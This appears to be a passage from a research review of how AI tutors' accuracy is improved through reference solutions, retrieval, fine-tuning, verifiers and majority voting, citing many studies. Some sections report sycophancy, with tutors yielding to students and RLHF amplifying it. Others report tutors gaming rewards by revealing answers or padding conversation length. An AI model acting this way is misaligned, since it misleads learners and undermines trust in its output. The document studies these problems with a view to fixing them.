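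Models favour certain methods even without a reference solution. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) simulated students working on 150 programming problems, each with three valid solutions. The tutors were four models with downloadable weights, and the student always proposed a different approach from the one the tutor had suggested. When the student's reasoning was sound, the tutors supported the approach, or gave advice that suited any approach, in only 34% to 47% of conversations. When the tutor instead opened by asking what the student had tried, the range was 46% to 59%, with a clear improvement for three of the four models. An opening question is easy to add, although another model judged the replies and simulated students may be easier or harder to follow than real ones.

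Teachers can also supply several reference solutions. The physics paper proposes another remedy, in which the system first checks whether the student is following the expert's path and, if not, uses the model's general knowledge instead. The authors accept that this feedback would contain more errors, because it would not be based on a reference solution.

### The Turkish high-school trial

The best-known classroom test of these safeguards took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, working paper, July 2024) compared plain GPT-4 with a version whose prompt contained solutions and teachers' advice. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

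Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. The main analysis covered classes to which the school had assigned students at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. In every session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took a closed-book exam with similar problems. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. The second had GPT Base, whose prompt contained the problem and a request to tutor the student. The third had GPT Tutor, whose prompt also contained one or more correct solutions, common mistakes with suggested responses, and instructions to give hints but not the full solution.

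One of the published prompts concerns a line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. It contains the answer and the four steps leading to it. If a student takes the slope to be 2, the number in front of x, the prompt instructs the model to warn that the equation isn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

Researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made an arithmetic mistake 8% of the time. The researchers could not run the same test on GPT Tutor, which was designed not to give answers. They say it "rarely makes mistakes" because it had the solution, but this is probably too confident. StudyLabs also supplied the correct answer, and 7% of its feedback still contained errors. In one task, it displayed the formula from the supplied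 solution and then explained a different method.

During practice, the textbook group scored 28 out of 100 on average. Students using GPT Base scored 14 points higher (48%), and those using GPT Tutor scored 36 points higher (127%). On the exam, which students took without AI help, the textbook group averaged 32. The GPT Base group scored 5 points lower (17%), and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, although its students believed they had done better.

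The researchers found little sign that GPT Base's wrong answers taught students bad mathematics. On problems where GPT Base more often got the method wrong, its users did much worse on the practice problem, but not measurably worse on the matching exam problem. Many students simply asked for the answer, and the researchers concluded that copying did most of the harm. Their estimate of the errors' effect is too imprecise to rule out some harm. Because GPT Tutor combined solutions with a refusal to give answers, the trial can't show how much either contributed.

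GPT-4's 51% is also out of date, since the best models of 2026 solved nearly all of the truss problems without help. For ordinary school mathematics, a reference solution now matters less for correct answers than for keeping the tutor to the course's method and notation.

Later trials do not show that plain chatbots generally harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay. Students with access to ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate test without AI, and 0.21 higher a week later. Most of those who used it asked for explanations and did not have it write the essay. Across 14 other studies, AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

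Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards using the same AI tool as a tutor. In four, including the Turkish trial, this raised later scores compared with unrestricted use. The other two found no clear gain, so instructions to withhold answers seem to help, but not reliably.

These safeguards also protect only students who use the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years while some grades practised mathematics with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which was configured to coach without giving answers. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, similar to the gain from Khan Academy without AI. In the second year, the median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

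Simple prompts can be enough for a good result with willing students and recent models. In summer 2026, *StudentBench* (2026) tested tutors built from two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for conversation. They produced gains on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, equivalent to those from human tutors. The analysis left out incomplete and low-effort sessions, so the result describes students who were trying. Test scores also can't show how often any of these tutors made a false statement.

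### Finding the right page of the notes

A teacher can write a reference solution for each exercise, but students also ask questions that nobody prepared for. Retrieval covers more of these by searching the course material. The tutor in *EduGuard* works roughly as follows:

1. **Split.** A program converts the material to text and cuts it into passages of 180 to 250 words. Code and error messages become separate passages.
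2. **Index.** A model turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A second index records exact words, which matter for things like the name of an error.
3. **Search.** The program looks for the student's question in both indexes, merges the results and keeps the five best passages.
4. **Insert.** It puts these passages into the prompt with the question and the course rules.

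Each passage carries a label with its source, so this kind of tutor can also cite the page it used, and the student can check it.

The search can return the wrong passage. A student who writes "why is this wrong??" gives it almost nothing to match, and beginners often don't know the term that the notes use. If the notes contain no relevant passage, the model answers from its training or misapplies a loosely related page. Even when the right passage reaches the prompt, the model can misread it, as StudyLabs did with its formula. A citation reveals this only if the student opens the page and compares it with the answer. Errors in the notes are another risk, since the physics experiment suggests that models will often follow a false reference.

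### What retrieval added in EduGuard

EduGuard, published in July 2026, combines retrieval with the claim-by-claim check already described. It classifies each request, then chooses one of five responses: explaining a concept, giving a hint, locating a bug, correcting a misconception, or refusing with some guidance. Llama 3.1 8B drafts the reply, and the system redrafts it if more than 20% of its claims lack support. The system also checks whether the draft gives away more than the course allows.

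Hossain and colleagues tested it on 600 programming queries written by instructors and teaching assistants. Three teaching assistants rated the replies without knowing which system produced them.

| System | Replies judged correct | Unsupported claims | Gave away too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 84.2% | 14.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 82.5% | 16.8% | 25.4% |
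| Llama with retrieval | 84.8% | 10.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama with retrieval and course rules | 87.4% | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| EduGuard | 90.1% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

Retrieval by itself cut Llama's unsupported claims by about a third but raised correct replies by only 2.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. These measures differ because a claim can be true without appearing in the notes. The retrieval-only version also gave away more solutions, though it lacked the strict prompt of the first two systems. When a student asked for the full code for a lab exercise, it returned nearly complete code based on the lab instructions. Even with the full system, raters did not accept the reply as correct for about one query in ten.

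The figures for unsupported claims need some caution. By the paper's definitions, the shares of claims supported and unsupported by the material should add up to 100%, but they add up to 94.3% for EduGuard and 73.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers presumably left some unsupported claims out of the count, though they do not explain which.

Sixty of the queries (10%) mixed Bangla and English, as many students in South Asia do when they learn technical subjects in English. The paper gives no separate score for these queries, but failed searches across the two languages, such as when a student spelled a Bangla term in Latin letters, made up 18% of the errors that the researchers examined. Students who mixed the languages probably got worse help than the overall score suggests. The most common failure, at 31%, was course material that lacked the necessary detail.

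EduGuard correctly answered 86.7% of 150 real questions from public programming forums, compared with 81.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Real students took part only in a small pilot, in which ten undergraduates did one task with each tutor. They averaged 81.2% on the test after using EduGuard and 74.2% after using GPT-4o-mini. With ten students, that difference could easily be chance.

### Mistakes that stay in the student's work

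Reference solutions and course notes mainly prevent a tutor from making false statements about the subject. They don't include a particular student's work, so they do little to stop the tutor from misquoting it, for example by saying "You wrote 3x + 5" when the student didn't.

Tutors with these aids still miss many student mistakes. In one EduGuard example, a student thought that arrays and linked lists, two ways of storing data, were the same because both hold many values. A tutor with retrieval replied with facts about them but never pointed out that the student was wrong. EduGuard treated the message as a misconception and contrasted the two structures. The example is a good argument for deciding what kind of help a student needs before searching the notes. But the paper gives no separate score for its 120 misconception queries, and it scored only one reply to each, so it can't show whether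 the tutor would keep correcting a student who insisted.

A list of common mistakes, like the one in the Turkish prompts, should help with the errors that teachers expect. Faulty reasoning is harder to detect when a student still gets the right answer, such as −3 for (−8) − (−5), because the answer matches the reference solution. GPT Tutor's prompt sensibly instructed the model to confirm any correct answer a student gave unaided and ask for an explanation. The explanation can reveal the faulty reasoning, but the model still has to recognise it.

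## What does fine-tuning a model for tutoring change?

A prompt can instruct a model to give hints and look for mistakes, but developers have trained most models mainly to answer questions. Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to give a good hint than an answer. Most published attempts aim to improve teaching, and their effect on accuracy depends heavily on the examples and rewards researchers choose.

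### Three ways to train on the bracket mistake

Suppose a student writes 3(x + 2) = 3x + 2 and a good tutor replies, "Look at the bracket again. What does the 3 do to the 2?"

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. A program gives the model a conversation up to the student's message and adjusts the model to make each token of a good tutoring reply more probable. After thousands of examples, the model tends to produce similar replies to student mistakes it has not seen. It also picks up the bad habits in the examples, and nothing in the data marks a reply as one to avoid.

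Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses pairs of replies. The worse reply here might be "Nice work! What's next?" Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for one pair is

loss = −w × log σ(β × (a − b))

where a = log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) and b = log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)).

- x is the prompt, including the conversation so far.
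- y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ the worse one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage.
- β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- w is the weight of the pair, which is 1 in the ordinary version.

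At the start, the two models are identical, so a and b are both 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 0.3 the loss falls to about 0.51. The loss depends only on the difference between a and b, so it can fall even if both replies become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability drops by a larger factor. Petukhova and colleagues add a small imitation term for the better reply to keep training stable.

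Reinforcement learning doesn't need a model reply to copy. The tutor holds whole conversations with another language model that plays the student, and a program scores each one. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor called TutorRL with this reward:

reward = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

After the conversation, the simulated student answers the problem several times, and r_sol is the share of correct answers. A judge model checks whether the tutor was helpful and whether it gave away the solution. If the conversation passes every check, r_ped is 1 and the reward is r_sol. Otherwise, r_ped is 0 and the program subtracts a penalty, λ. With three out of four answers correct and λ = 0.5, the reward is 0.75 for a conversation that passes and 0.25 for one in which the tutor told the student 3x + 6. The program compares eight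 conversations about each problem and makes the tutor's turns in those with higher rewards more probable.

This reward has no separate term for false statements, so misquoting the student lowers the tutor's reward only if the student then gets the answer wrong or the judge flags the misquote.

### Training on deliberately spoiled replies

Petukhova and colleagues combined imitation with DPO. Their imitation data included about 190,000 tutor turns from two collections of mathematics conversations. In MathDial, human teachers tutored simulated students. The other collection supplied nine-tenths of the turns. It came from *SocraticLM* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 played a teacher, a student and a "dean" who revised the teacher's turns.

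The preference pairs came from 5,878 wrong solutions that language models had written and that stood in for students' work. GPT-5 received each solution, along with the correct one and the location of the error, and wrote a good tutor reply. GPT-4.1 then produced five worse versions, changing as little as possible and spoiling a different quality each time. This gave 29,390 pairs. For the bracket mistake, the worse replies might look like this:

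| Quality spoiled | Possible worse reply |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | "The 3 multiplies only the x, so 3x + 2 is right." |
| Identifying the mistake | "Nice work! What's next?" |
| Targeting the misconception | "Remember to check your algebra." |
| Withholding the answer | "The 3 multiplies the 2 as well, so it's 3x + 6." |
| Clarity | "What about the 3 and the other one?" |

Many of the supposedly unclear replies turned out to be reasonable paraphrases, so the researchers gave those pairs half the weight of the others. They also added 3,769 correct solutions to the imitation data, each followed by brief praise and an offer to continue. They made no preference pairs from correct work.

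They trained each of two small Qwen models under four conditions, giving it the dialogue alone, the dialogue with a flag stating whether the student's solution was correct, the dialogue with a reference solution, or the dialogue with both. They also trained GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, with the dialogue, flag and reference solution. GPT-5 then checked 1,000 replies from each tutor for factual errors. The student was wrong in just under half of the cases.

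| Tutor | All replies factually correct | When the student was wrong | When the student was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 11.7% | 3.1% | 19.6% |
| Imitation, dialogue only | 43.1% | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Imitation then DPO, dialogue only | 32.9% | 24.6% | 40.5% |
| Imitation then DPO, with flag | 58.3% | 39.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 13.7% | 2.1% | 24.4% |
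| Imitation, dialogue only | 46.3% | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| Imitation then DPO, dialogue only | 48.4% | 42.2% | 54.1% |
| Imitation then DPO, with flag and solution | 60.1% | 42.6% | 76.2% |
| The same, with 20,000 more pairs | 70.1% | 57.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, before training | 38.1% | 15.9% | 58.5% |
| Imitation, with flag and solution | 84.4% | 75.6% | 92.5% |
| Imitation then DPO, with flag and solution | 66.7% | 70.6% | 63.1% |
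| SocraticLM, dialogue only | 50.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% |
| TutorRL, dialogue only | 39.8% | 33.4% | 45.7% |

Preference training on dialogue alone made Qwen3-4B less accurate overall, and the whole loss came from conversations in which the student was right. Qwen3-8B also lost accuracy on correct work, but gained more on incorrect work. Both models probably got worse on correct work because every preference pair began with a wrong solution, so the training repeatedly rewarded finding a fault.

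A correctness flag helped but did not always prevent this. Even with the flag, GPT-4.1-nano got much worse on correct work after DPO. In one published example, a student had correctly multiplied 23 slices of cheesecake by $4, and the tutor asked whether the student meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23. An obvious next step would be to try pairs built from correct work, in which the worse reply invents an error.

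In models trained only by imitation, the flag helped more than the reference solution. It raised Qwen3-4B from 43.1% to 56.1%, while the solution raised it only to 48.6%, and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. A tutor with a solution still has to compare it with the student's work, whereas the flag gives the result of that comparison. But in a real course something has to produce the flag, and a program that checks only final answers would wrongly mark the pupil who reached −3 by faulty reasoning as correct. Petukhova and colleagues therefore treat the conditions with extra information as upper bounds.

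The clearest success was on a narrow problem, the best Qwen3-8B tutor's habit of copying a wrong number from the exercise or the student's work. The researchers made 20,000 more pairs in which only the numbers differed, and accuracy rose by ten percentage points. But this tutor also had a flag and a reference solution, which SocraticLM and TutorRL lacked. With only the dialogue, Qwen3-8B reached 48.4%, slightly below SocraticLM's 50.2%.

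### How far to trust GPT-5's judgments

GPT-5 came first in the test, but it was also the judge and had written the preferred replies in the training pairs. For each student, the judge was shown a reference reply for comparison, and GPT-5 had written about half of these too. If GPT-5 favours its own style, its judgments would favour both itself and the tutors trained to write like it.

This bias is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 96.2% to 11.7%, but it makes the exact figures unreliable. Under the judging instructions, a reply also failed if it had any factual problem, however small. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as judge and found no false or misleading statements in 82% of replies by a Llama 3.1 8B not fine-tuned for tutoring, an older model about the size of Qwen3-8B. The two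 studies used different test conversations and prompts, so such percentages are useful only for comparing tutors within the same study.

Petukhova and colleagues also asked ten people, from master's students to professors, to compare replies in 35 conversations. The annotators preferred Qwen3-8B after imitation to the untrained version in 67.6% of comparisons, often because the untrained model's reply contained errors. This supports the gain from imitation without relying on GPT-5. The case for adding DPO is weaker, because annotators preferred the final version to the imitation version in 35.3% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or preferences for the imitation version. They preferred the final version to GPT-5 in 54.3% of comparisons, which is too close to half to separate the two in so small a sample. When they rejected GPT-5's reply, it was usually for giving away the final answer.

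### Accurate because there is little to get wrong

SocraticLM's 50.2% partly reflects how few claims its replies make. In one exercise, the number of cookies Matt may have is two more than half the number of carrot sticks he eats, and he wants five cookies. He needs to eat six carrot sticks, but the student answered three. SocraticLM replied, "How many carrot strips can Matt have?" This reply contains no error about the subject or the student's work, but it does little more than repeat the exercise.

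Petukhova and colleagues read SocraticLM's replies and found that such questions are common. GPT-5 found a clear sign that the student had made a mistake in only 4.6% of the factually correct replies. A smaller evaluation model rated 92% of the same replies as giving the student something to act on, but almost any question does that.

Multiplying the accuracy rate by the rate of identifying the mistake gives a better idea of what a student with a wrong answer receives. By GPT-5's judgments, about 92% of its own replies to wrong work were accurate and made clear that there was a mistake. The figure was about 33% for the best Qwen3-8B tutor and 2% for SocraticLM. The Qwen tutor missed or misdescribed many mistakes even though its prompt stated that the student was wrong.

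The scores on correct work have a similar weakness. After training, Qwen3-8B replied to a correct solution with "Nicely completed. Would you like more practice?" This reply is suitable, but the model had already received the flag marking the solution as correct, and the reply makes no other claim that could be false. A rise in accuracy from learning to give such replies doesn't show that the model understands students' work better.

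### Does a better teaching style cost accuracy?

The TutorRL experiments show how strongly the reward shapes a tutor's behaviour. Before training, a tutor based on Qwen2.5-7B raised the simulated student's success rate by 11.3 percentage points and gave away the solution in 29.3% of conversations. Reinforcement learning with no penalty (λ = 0) increased the gain to 36.2 points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With a penalty of λ = 0.75, the gain was 25.3 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 10.6%.

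Three studies measured accuracy before and after training, each in its own way, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

| Measure | Before | Imitation | Preference or reinforcement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems solved (Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues) | 86.8% | 79.5% | 86.1% |
| Harder mathematics problems solved (Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues) | 75.4% | 66.0% | 73.6% |
| Replies without false or misleading statements (Scarlatos and colleagues) | 82% | 86% | 97% |
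| Accuracy score for whole conversations (Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*) | 87.9 | 83.5 | 94.0 |

Imitation training reduced accuracy in two of the studies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning avoids this loss, and that is nearly true of the results in the table. On a separate tutoring benchmark, however, the untrained model solved 87% of problems, while two of their trained tutors solved 79% and 83%. Reinforcement learning also didn't make the tutors better at locating students' mistakes.

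The examples a model learns to imitate can matter more than the training method. When Scarlatos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on replies written by crowd workers playing tutors, the share of its replies that correctly pinpointed the student's mistake fell from 70% to 23%. The crowd workers' own replies had done so 58% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's replies instead raised the share to 90%, and DPO then raised it to 92%. GPT-4o was again both a source of training replies and the judge. Still, a school that fine-tunes a tutor on its own teachers' chat logs should check how those teachers respond to mistakes, since brief human replies may leave a lot out.

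Chang and colleagues rewarded their tutor for eight qualities, including accuracy. Their score of 94.0 comes from the reward model they had built for training, while an outside judge found a smaller improvement, from 85.7 to 88.6. Early versions of the tutor stretched conversations from about 7 rounds to more than 16, until the researchers penalised unnecessary length. In a blind comparison, experienced teachers usually preferred the trained tutor to the original model, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, general models with a tutoring prompt, to the trained tutor.

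Training can therefore avoid a loss of accuracy, at least in simulation, if it also rewards accuracy. The realism of the simulated student matters too. In an experiment with chess tutors, *StudentSim* (2026) found that training with a purpose-trained student simulator produced a better tutor than training with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Chess suits this kind of experiment better than most school subjects do, because a chess program can score every position precisely.

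Google took a different approach to preserving accuracy when it trained LearnLM from Gemini 1.5 Pro. *LearnLM* (2024) describes how the team began each training conversation with a system prompt stating the teaching behaviour used in it, such as withholding the answer. This taught the model to follow a teacher's instructions instead of adopting one fixed style. The team first trained the model by imitation, then asked people which replies followed the instructions better. It used these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts people's ratings, and used that model for reinforcement learning. The team found this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), much more effective than imitation alone.

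The LearnLM team mixed teaching data into Gemini's general training so that the model would not "forget" its reasoning and factual knowledge. Education experts who played students in conversations with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no substantial preference between the two, but experts who read the conversations preferred LearnLM's teaching. These preferences do not measure how many factual errors each model made.

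### Training a tutor not to give way

Training a model to teach may do little to reduce sycophancy. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that rewarding helpfulness or teaching quality does not guarantee that a tutor will resist pressure. They urge developers to train tutors to stay "kind-but-correct", but leave tests of possible remedies to future work. It seems that no published tutor has been trained specifically against sycophancy.

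Research on general models suggests that some training could make sycophancy worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those the reward model scores highly. A tutor would be at risk if its raters did not check the algebra and favored replies that spared the student's feelings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also made models more sycophantic, even though the instructions for making replies warmer asked for every factual detail to stay the same. Scarlatos and colleagues reward encouragement and Chang and colleagues reward emotional support, though both also reward accuracy.

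The preference pairs in Petukhova and colleagues' study could not have taught a tutor to stand by a correction when a student disputes it, because each contained only the exercise, one student solution and one tutor reply. A suitable pair would start after the student has responded to a correction with "My notes say it's 3x + 2." The preferred reply would suggest looking at the notes together and trying x = 1, and the rejected reply would apologise and agree. DPO could use such pairs without any change to its loss. The training set would also need cases in which the student is right to object, or the tutor might learn to reject every challenge.

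Bias also needs separate attention. Petukhova and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may contain biases in tone or teaching style, and none of the five qualities they spoiled concerns fair treatment. If GPT-5's example replies demanded more of some students than others, the tutor could learn to do the same by imitating them.

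## How can an answer be verified before the student sees it?

Some tutors hold back each draft reply until a verifier has checked it, because neither a good prompt nor fine-tuning can guarantee that a particular reply is correct. The most trustworthy verifiers don't use a language model, but they can check only a small part of what a tutor writes.

### Running the student's code

In a programming course, software can test a student's program by running it on a set of inputs and comparing the results with correct outputs written by an instructor. The program runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment where faulty code can do no damage. Suppose a function should return 3(x + 2), but a student's version returns 3x + 2. For an input of 1, the correct output is 9, but the program returns 5. Because the test has already shown that the program is wrong, the tutor only has to explain why.

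*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university data structures courses. When an instructor enables code execution, the system compiles the student's code, runs it against tests and passes the results to the model. The model may describe the results but never decides whether the code is correct.

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. A function meant to return the absolute value of a number could return the number unchanged and pass any test with a positive input. The tests also check only the program, not the tutor's explanation of it. A tutor could correctly report that the function returned 5 instead of 9 and then blame the wrong line.

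Tests written by a language model can themselves be wrong. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) followed 215 students in a US university's Python course in autumn 2025. When a program failed the instructor's tests, GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote an extra test meant to expose the bug. Only 66% of these tests were valid, meaning that the student's program failed them and the reference solution passed. Another 24% failed the reference solution too, so a student who tried to satisfy one was working towards a wrong answer. The remaining 10% didn't expose a bug. A tutor could run each new test on both programs before showing it, and discard the invalid ones.

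### Checking equations by computer

Substituting x = 1 exposes the bracket mistake, and this check is easy to automate. A program picks out the equations in a draft, converts them into a form that a computer algebra system accepts, and tries several values for x. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) applies this check to a model's reasoning as the model generates it. The check has four possible outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, the software can't evaluate it, or time runs out. Only a failure interrupts the model, and the check can then supply the two unequal values for the correction. The check runs on an ordinary processor while the model continues on its own chips, so it adds little delay or cost.

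Substituting numbers into an equation shows only whether it holds at those values. For example, x² = x holds at 0 and 1, so a check limited to those values would wrongly accept it as true for every x. Trying more values makes such errors unlikely.

Translating a solution into statements that software can check is a bigger problem. The line 3(x + 2) = 12 is an equation to solve, true only when x is 2, and a program that treats it as a statement about every x will wrongly mark it as false. In *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), a language model turns each step into a formal statement before the checking tools test it. If a model translates a student's incorrect expansion of 3(x + 2), 3x + 2, as 3x + 6, the software will verify the step and miss the student's error.

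Many tutoring errors, such as "only the x gets multiplied", contain no equation. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that the reasoning in essays doesn't reduce to strict logical rules.

Adding an algebra checker can make a system worse. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system that split each problem into parts, had a model solve them, checked the parts with computer algebra and combined the results. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but the full system got 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems right in three runs, while the model alone got all 20 right every time. The model often split the problems badly, and checking the parts couldn't fix that. The checker did catch some real errors, including a wrong discriminant in a quadratic. These results suggest letting a strong model solve the problem in its own way and checking the result afterwards.

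### Comparing the student's work with a solution

If the exercise has a reference solution, computer algebra can also compare final answers with it and accept equivalent forms, such as 6 + 3x for 3x + 6. This simple check would prevent some correct answers from being marked wrong. In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, the journalist Jill Barshay describes typing the same correct answer to an algebra problem three times before Khanmigo accepted it.

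*DICE* (2026) checks only the tutor's decision to accept an answer and move on, where a mistake does the most harm. A verifier receives the problem, the reference answer, the conversation and the student's latest response, and labels that response correct, incorrect or unclear. The paper also warns that a tutor can avoid accepting wrong answers by rarely accepting any, but it then keeps questioning students who are already right.

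To give a useful hint, a tutor needs to know more than whether the final answer is right. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024), one model looks for the student's first wrong step, and its finding goes into the prompt of the model that writes the reply. The researchers tested this on about 1,000 solutions to school word problems. GPT-3.5 had generated the wrong solutions, and teachers had marked the first mistake in each.

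They tried several ways of describing the student's mistake. In one, a model wrote a short description. In another, a program matched the student's steps to the most similar steps in a correct solution, without reordering either, and listed any missing or extra steps.

The models did not reliably find the first error in a student's solution, even when given a worked solution. Llama 3 70B scored 0.89 out of 1 for deciding whether the student's solution was right, but only 0.70 for locating the first mistake. Without the worked solution, the scores were 0.66 and 0.56.

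The extra stage still helped. Teachers judged 62.5% of GPT-3.5's replies correct when its prompt contained a written description of the error, compared with 37.5% when it replied directly. The test covered only 40 conversations, and the teachers often disagreed with one another. Mistakes in the description also carried over into the reply. With Llama 3 70B, 71% of replies were correct when the description was right, compared with 33% when it was wrong.

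Newer models still have trouble with valid solutions that look unusual. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026), three open-weight models judged worked solutions to linear equations. They accepted 92% to 98% of the valid solutions that followed the usual route, but rejected 76% to 85% of the valid ones that took a detour, such as doubling both sides first. Fine-tuning largely fixed this in Phi-4-Reasoning, but the method that worked best for that model made Qwen3-14B accept most of the faulty solutions. These are fairly small models, and the study doesn't show how the best models of 2026 would do.

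The labels in this experiment came from an ordinary program that checks whether each line follows from the one before. For most steps, it checks that the two lines have the same solutions. Steps such as squaring both sides can add false solutions, so the program requires the student to test the results in the original equation.

Schools could use such a program directly to check typed equations. If a student goes from 3(x + 2) = 12 to x + 2 = 4, both lines give x = 2 and the step passes, whatever method the answer key uses. If the student instead writes 3x + 2 = 12, the solution changes to 10/3, so the program identifies that line as the first wrong one and the language model only has to write the hint.

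### Ten samples and a vote

When no program can check the answer and no reference solution exists, a tutor can solve the problem several times and keep the most common final answer, a method called *self-consistency*. The best-known test of this method in teaching is *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024). It used the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5, so its error rates are out of date.

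Pardos and Bhandari asked ChatGPT to solve 75 textbook problems and treated each worked solution as a possible hint. Six undergraduates checked each hint for a correct answer, correct working and appropriate language. On average, 32% of the hints failed, and every failed hint had both a wrong answer and wrong working. The researchers then generated ten solutions to each problem, grouped them by final answer and kept the largest group.

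| Subject | Single hints that failed | Errors after ten samples and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

The study also measured learning. Between February and May 2023, 274 adults recruited online took a three-question test, practised on five problems and took the same test again. Those who could see ChatGPT's hints gained 17.0 percentage points, those with hints by human tutors gained 11.6, and those with no hints gained 1.9. The gain with ChatGPT was significantly larger than with no hints, but not significantly different from the gain with human hints. The ChatGPT group had started about ten points below the others, which left it more room to improve.

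One of the researchers in this trial had checked single ChatGPT solutions by hand and removed the wrong ones before any learner saw them, so the trial did not test the vote. The results show that correct hints from ChatGPT helped these adults, but they don't show whether ten samples and a vote can safely replace the hand check. The undergraduates needed about 38 seconds to check each hint, which is little time for a fixed set of exercises.

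### Why nine samples are not nine opinions

A simple calculation shows how voting can help. Suppose a model takes nine independent samples and each has probability p of being right. The chance that at least five are right is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. At p = 70%, the chance of a correct majority is about 90%. At p = 40%, it is about 27%, so voting makes a model that is usually wrong on a question wrong even more often.

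The average error rate alone can't explain the difference between algebra and statistics. ChatGPT was right on 53% of the single hints in intermediate algebra, which by this calculation would give a correct majority only about 57% of the time, but the vote was right 98% of the time. Bad luck in the single hints may explain part of this gap, since there were only 15 problems. The right answer can also win the vote without a majority. If four of nine samples agree on the right answer and the other five give five different wrong ones, it still wins.

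In statistics, ChatGPT's individual hints were correct more often, but voting across its samples still produced a wrong answer on about three of the 24 problems. The samples for those problems probably repeated the same wrong answer, perhaps because ChatGPT consistently misread the question or applied the wrong rule.

Such repetition is common because all the samples come from the same model and the same prompt. If a model has learned to expand 3(x + 2) as 3x + 2, nearly every sample will repeat the mistake. A model that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest has an average accuracy of 70%, as in the calculation, but voting would not raise it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and all 15 further samples agree with it. Comparing samples cannot distinguish such an error from a confident correct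 answer.

The appendix to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for votes that tend to be right or wrong together. With N votes and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the votes are uncorrelated, this shrinks towards zero as N grows. At a correlation of 0.3, nine votes are equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes never raises that equivalent number above 3.3.

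Newer models get more answers right, but they also repeat the same wrong answers more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. For the larger model, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

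Voting still helped a little on average. On the same problems, models that reasoned were right about 95% of the time with one sample, and voting over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points. Models that didn't reason gained 3.5 points. In both cases, voting removed about a quarter of the errors.

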